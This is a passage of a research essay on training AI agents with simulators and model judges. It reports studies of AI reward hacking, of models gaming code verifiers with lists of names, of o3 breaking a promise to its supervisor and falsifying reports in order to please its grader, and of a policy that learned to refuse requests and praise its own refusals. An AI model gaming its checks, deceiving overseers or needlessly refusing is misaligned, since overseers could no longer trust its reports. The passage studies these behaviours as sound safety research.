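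Developers should start testing in the real environment early and continue throughout training. Even small tests can catch a serious problem. If an agent succeeds in 70% of simulated tasks but only 50% of real ones, 50 real attempts estimate the real success rate with a standard error of about 7 points, small enough to reveal the gap. Developers should use the real scores to choose which version of the policy to keep. They can also take actions from simulated runs, replay them in the real environment, and check how often they remain valid, as *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) did for its simulator, Trace2Env.

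If a policy has learned to exploit an error in the simulator, the best data for correcting that error comes from running the policy in the real environment. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, and the simulated box jumped into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, where the box did not move, and used the recordings to correct the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed a general version of this loop, which alternates between running the current policy in the real environment and training the simulator further.

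The corrections may not need much data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found that a video-based simulator's errors were concentrated in situations its training data covered poorly. By collecting data where they expected errors, they adapted the simulator to new environments with as few as 50 real runs. A language model used as a simulator may not need retraining. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model predicts the results of proposed AI experiments. The system runs a few of the proposals with the highest predicted results and adds the true outcomes to the model's prompt. This checks the predictions most likely to be too high because a proposal exploited an error in the simulator.

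The same paper describes an alternative called WMRL, which uses real results to rescale the predictions with a function that preserves their order. Rescaling can correct a simulator that is too optimistic overall, but it can't fix the order when a worthless proposal has a higher prediction than a good one.

Where the real environment allows it, the last stage of training should take place there, with a reward that doesn't come from the simulator. DreamGym's 5,000 transitions are about 500 runs, or some 60 GRPO groups of eight. That was enough to add several points on WebShop and ALFWorld, where agents already succeeded in most tasks. On WebArena, an agent with a 12% success rate would succeed in only about 60 of 500 runs, leaving much less success to reinforce.

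## Whether a model's judgement can stand in for the true objective

Testing an agent in the real environment only helps if someone can recognise success there. When a goal is hard to write as code, developers usually have to choose between a language model's judgement and a rule that covers part of the goal. Either way, the score has to match what people want, even on the unusual outputs that training produces. The agent also has to keep doing what people want when nobody is scoring it.

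### Asking a model instead of writing a formula

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person wishes for her to be further from the building's centre, but throwing her out of it would also grant that wish. Hand-written rewards that leave out something their author cares about fail in the same way, as when the cyclist earned its bonus by riding in circles.

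Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had made specifying the right goal for a machine easier than MIRI's researchers had expected. He distinguished understanding human values from having a usable function for them. A system might understand what people want but lie about it or stay silent, whereas a function gives the value of any outcome on request. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to providing such a function, since it could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person. MIRI had described getting a machine to pursue the right goal as a second hard problem, and Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

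One participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay reduced the proposal to code that calls GPT and asks it what's good. Such code uses the model as a judge, and Kwon and colleagues' negotiation results support Barnett on a small scale. But a question in plain English can be as incomplete as a formula. When the prompt asked only whether Alice, the negotiating agent, was stubborn, she sometimes failed to reach a deal. Asking whether the user would be happy with the result would use more of the model's knowledge, but would also leave more to its judgement.

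Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the machine's own preferences, and accurate predictions don't put it there. Barnett answered that he had explicitly avoided saying that MIRI expected a superintelligence to have trouble with such predictions. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, objected that being able to answer ethical questions as well as a person is not enough to identify goals that remain good when a very powerful system optimises them.

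Another participant pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask what's good" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it makes AI safe. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model built into the system could share all of its context. This is a good answer about speed and context, but it doesn't address Soares's objection. Vojta Kovarik made a similar point in the same discussion. He accepted that current models care about human preferences but asked whether this would survive much stronger optimisation. For models used as judges, experiments can at least test whether it does.

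### Judges under pressure

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes the case for pessimism about using a model's judgement in place of the true objective. Many safety proposals use helper systems to train or check a main system. A helper is most at risk when it supplies the training signal, because training then rewards the main system for exploiting it. The essay rates this risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, and as low to medium for a tool that only audits the main system. Developers can also create pressure to exploit an audit if they use its results to stop runs or change their settings. Gold checks also slowly lose their independence if developers keep using them to choose policies.

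The essay's main evidence comes from Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. Their program won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. The exploit also worked on two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected it to be a hard case, since Go programs are built to withstand opponents. Their result shows that a program can perform excellently on average and still have weaknesses that a search will find. The judge that agreed closely with people but accepted a colon as a correct answer is a milder example of this kind of weakness.

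Ordinary training can find strategies that fool strong judges, even though it is not a deliberate attack like the one in Go. Such strategies may be harder to find this way, because the policy starts from fairly sensible behaviour, gets a limited number of updates, and can only reinforce outputs it already produces. Judges may also become more robust as models improve. The essay accepts that capability often helps, and its subjective guesses from 2023 are a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms society, 45% that they will do so afterwards, and 35% that they never will. In later experiments, stronger judges did tend to take longer to fool, but the policy that learned in ordinary training to refuse requests and praise its refusals fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

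Human judges are fallible too. Barnett's standard was an average person, and FAR.AI's essay notes that a system can learn to trick the people who correct it. Replacing language model judges with people would therefore change which exploits work but would not remove the problem. The objection applies to any fallible judge that a policy can query many times, and especially to language models, which are cheap enough to query millions of times.

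### A harmful switch that training never makes

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every useful proxy is hackable when policies can mix actions freely, which seems to rule out all of these substitutes. Suppose the shopping agent can buy the right sneakers, buy them in the wrong colour, or buy nothing. The true rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the judge gives 1, 0.4 and 0, so it ranks the outcomes correctly.

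Suppose one agent always buys the wrong colour, and another buys the right pair half the time and nothing otherwise. The second agent gets a higher average score from the judge (0.5 against 0.4) but a lower true reward (0.5 against 0.6), so the proxy is hackable. To rule out every such reversal, the judge would have to score the wrong colour at exactly 0.6. If an agent had to choose the same outcome every time, there would be only three policies, and the original judge would be unhackable.

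Training on this judge can still work perfectly. Consider an idealised small update with learning rate $\eta$, which changes each output's probability in proportion to that probability times the output's advantage. The average true reward then changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \eta\,\text{Cov}_\pi(R, \hat R).$$

The covariance is positive when the judge tends to prefer better outputs. If the judge ranks all outcomes correctly, the covariance can't be negative, so this kind of training never lowers the true reward. The updates therefore never make the harmful switch, even though it exists, and an agent that sometimes buys the right pair will eventually always do so.

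The covariance can change sign if the judge ranks even one outcome wrongly. Suppose it scores the right purchase 0.9 and a false claim to have made that purchase 1. While false claims are very rare and the other three outcomes are equally common, the covariance is about 0.15, so training raises the true reward. Later, when only right purchases and false claims remain, the covariance is $-0.1x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of false claims, and every further gain in the judge's score lowers the true reward.

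True reward therefore rises and then falls, as it does in over-optimised language models. Updates to a real neural network also change outputs that weren't sampled, so the formula is only a guide. A developer can't calculate this covariance without some measure of the true reward.

### Gaps in rule-based rewards

A checker written in code is not necessarily safer than a model's judgement. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east. In a simple example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that trains with a red car go east. But an answer that just lists train 0 as eastbound also gives every train the right label, so a checker that tests only the labels accepts it.

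To detect these lists, the researchers renamed the trains and cars but kept their colours and directions. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. The table shows results on the 250 hardest tasks.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Answers that passed only by using names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
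| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, known as RLVR. None of the models they classed as trained without RLVR used shortcuts. But RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Two OLMo 3 models trained with it used none, while OLMo 3.1, which had more of the same training, used some. The researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models.

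Their controlled experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice for about 500 steps, changing only the checker between runs. In the run with the original checker, the reward from that checker and the reward under renaming began to separate around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with renaming built into the checker, the gap stayed near zero.

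The repair was simple because the researchers could specify that the names shouldn't matter. A language model asked whether the answer was a general rule might have rejected a plain list even if nobody had anticipated the trick, but the researchers didn't test this. GPT-5 also produced a disguised version that put the names of individual cars inside something that looked like a rule. A language model judge might have missed this version, but the renaming test detected it.

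Hand-written rewards can also do surprisingly well on open-ended tasks. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained chatbots on a formula instead of a learned reward model. They started by rewarding length alone. Scores from a separate reward model, used as the gold check, rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell. For open-ended questions, they then multiplied length by a measure of non-repetition and a measure of relevance:

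$$r = \frac{\text{words}}{100} \times \frac{\text{distinct three-word sequences}}{\text{all three-word sequences}} \times \text{relevance to the question}.$$

For questions with a definite answer, the reward left out the length term and used similarity to a reference answer. With this combination, the gold score rose throughout training, and the resulting chatbots often outperformed ones trained with UltraRM-13B, a strong learned reward model at the time.

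The formula still relies partly on learned judgement, because an embedding model measured relevance and GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types. The gold check was itself a model trained on AI feedback and may also favour long, relevant answers. Still, a few visible features were competitive with a large learned scorer, and a developer can inspect and correct them one at a time. Barnett's argument is most persuasive where nobody can list the features that matter. When someone can list them, a language model may work best as a check for what the code leaves out.

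### What the agent comes to aim at

Even if the judge never makes a mistake during training, the agent may not adopt the intended goal, which is Yudkowsky's second problem. An agent that does what the user wants and one that does whatever the judge rewards behave identically as long as the judge rewards the right thing. If the judge is wrong or absent, only the agent that does what the user wants can be relied on.

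Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish the two. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is an unreliable way to measure this, because a capable model may recognise the test and choose the answer it thinks the evaluator wants. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. These described what the grader and another authority preferred, but not how AI models behaved.

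In early trials, the documents described only one authority, and this didn't work. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style might conclude that users liked it too. The final design therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers some behaviour $f$ and the developer $D$ prefers the opposite, while a second copy learns the reverse. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which the two copies show the behaviour, the measure is

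$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive value means the model favours the grader. To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right authority in most cases, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of coding tasks. The researchers think they trained that model less successfully than the others.

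They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant only to improve capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | $\Delta_f$ |
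|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The same gap widened in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report. It also widened for neutral choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, but changed much less for conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two.

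The documents described an automatic code grader, so the result is about reinforcement learning in general, not language model judges specifically. It also may not hold for every training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it by comparing versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 also avoided the shortcuts in the train puzzles, so its training may have been too short or too different to produce either behaviour.

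### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The covariance formula also works for traits other than true reward. For any trait $z$ of an output, such as politeness or reasoning about the grader, the expected change is

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[z] = \underbrace{\eta\,\text{Cov}_\pi(z, \hat R)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\Delta z]}_{\text{transmission}}.$$

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, divides the change in a trait's average into selection and transmission. In reinforcement learning, selection is the change that comes from high-scoring outputs becoming more common, and transmission is the change in the trait for a given output. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features of a model's internal activity during 20 GRPO updates on grade-school mathematics. Training changed only the layers after the one measured, so transmission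 was zero. The equation tracked the changes accurately, and a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became stronger or weaker. A trait that happens to correlate with reward can therefore spread even if no one intended to reward it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

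Training on more environments can make a general strategy, such as reasoning about the grader, more common than a trick that works in only one environment. Suppose a model starts by reasoning about its grader in 1 of every 10,000 attempts in any environment, and uses a particular trick in 1 of every 100 attempts in the only environment where the trick works. Over a million attempts, the general strategy appears about 100 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over ten environments, the trick appears about 1,000 times, but with a thousand environments it appears only about ten times. The general strategy becomes the more common one above 100 environments, or above 1,000 if it starts ten times rarer.

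*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, found the same kind of trade-off, with a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot separating the cases where reward-seeking prevails from those where it doesn't. The argument assumes that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. If the model learns a separate habit in each environment, the general strategy loses its advantage. The count also applies to desirable strategies, since working out what the user wants is useful in many environments too. Varied training favours reward-seeking over that strategy only if the grader and the user disagree often enough, or if reward-seeking was more common or easier to learn from the start.

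Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motivations training could favour in this way, and that it's far from certain any of them will arise.

### Wider misbehaviour after reward hacking

Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. According to Højmark and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that after a model had learned overt reward hacking, it showed more misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. This may be because the model learned to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

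Højmark and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with this. They tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. On a choice of coding style unrelated to hacking, beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, hacking training raised the shift from 2 points to 15. The shift grew in both models, but by such different amounts that the effect on a third model is hard to predict.

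If hacking spreads in this way, a judge's mistakes do harm beyond the wrong outputs it accepts, because a policy that learns to insert fake praise may also become more likely to deceive people elsewhere. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable in this setting. Hacking then no longer conflicts with the instructions, so the model is less likely to learn to ignore what people want. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly works but can still have undesirable effects.

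Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the situations used in training. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios. In their replication, 100 steps of GRPO on GPT-OSS-20B improved these traits in areas not used for training, raised scores on other alignment tests, and made the model harder to corrupt with hostile role-play prompts. The effects were much weaker on other models. These results partly support Barnett's optimism, since training on an approximate score improved behaviour in cases the score did not cover. However, a reward-seeking model could also do well on alignment tests if it believed that graders reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues' method could help to distinguish such a model from one whose traits had improved.

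### Judges and policies from the same family

Developers often use a judge from the same model family as the policy. Barnett's defenders saw shared knowledge as an advantage, because it lets the judge follow the policy's decisions. But the two models may also share misconceptions, in which case the judge can reward the policy's mistakes without the policy having to search for an exploit.

Suppose there are $n$ kinds of mistake. The policy makes mistake $k$ in a share $p_k$ of its outputs, and the judge accepts that mistake with probability $f_k$. The share of all outputs that are accepted mistakes is

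$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k f_k = n\big(\bar p \bar f + \text{Cov}(p, f)\big),$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar f$ are averages over the kinds of mistake. For example, let there be ten kinds, with mistakes making up 10% of outputs in total and the judge accepting 10% of kinds. If the policy's errors and the judge's are unrelated, about 1% of outputs are accepted mistakes. If the policy makes only one kind of mistake, and it's the one kind that the judge always accepts, the figure is 10%. A test that gave equal weight to every kind would report a false-positive rate of 10% in both cases.

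Mistakes that the judge shares with the model being trained can also be hard to notice during training. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group contain the same misconception and the judge accepts them all, every advantage is zero. The high rewards give no sign of a problem, and the update does not correct the mistake.

It isn't clear how much of this overlap comes from the models belonging to one family. The Go exploit transferred between separately developed programs, and policies built on Llama fooled judges from other developers. Different companies train on much of the same text, and many models learn from each other's outputs. FAR.AI's essay suggests that copies of one model may be especially vulnerable to each other, because a model may have information about its own weaknesses. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), models trained on four games with built-in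 loopholes, including one based on self-evaluation, often learned to exploit the loopholes.

Using a judge from a different model family than the policy is a sensible precaution, but the two may still share mistakes. A better test is to audit a sample of the judge's verdicts against human labels, which can show whether the judge accepts the policy's most common mistakes more often than its other mistakes. If people can't recognise the mistakes either, the check needs evidence from outside the models, such as a repeated experiment.
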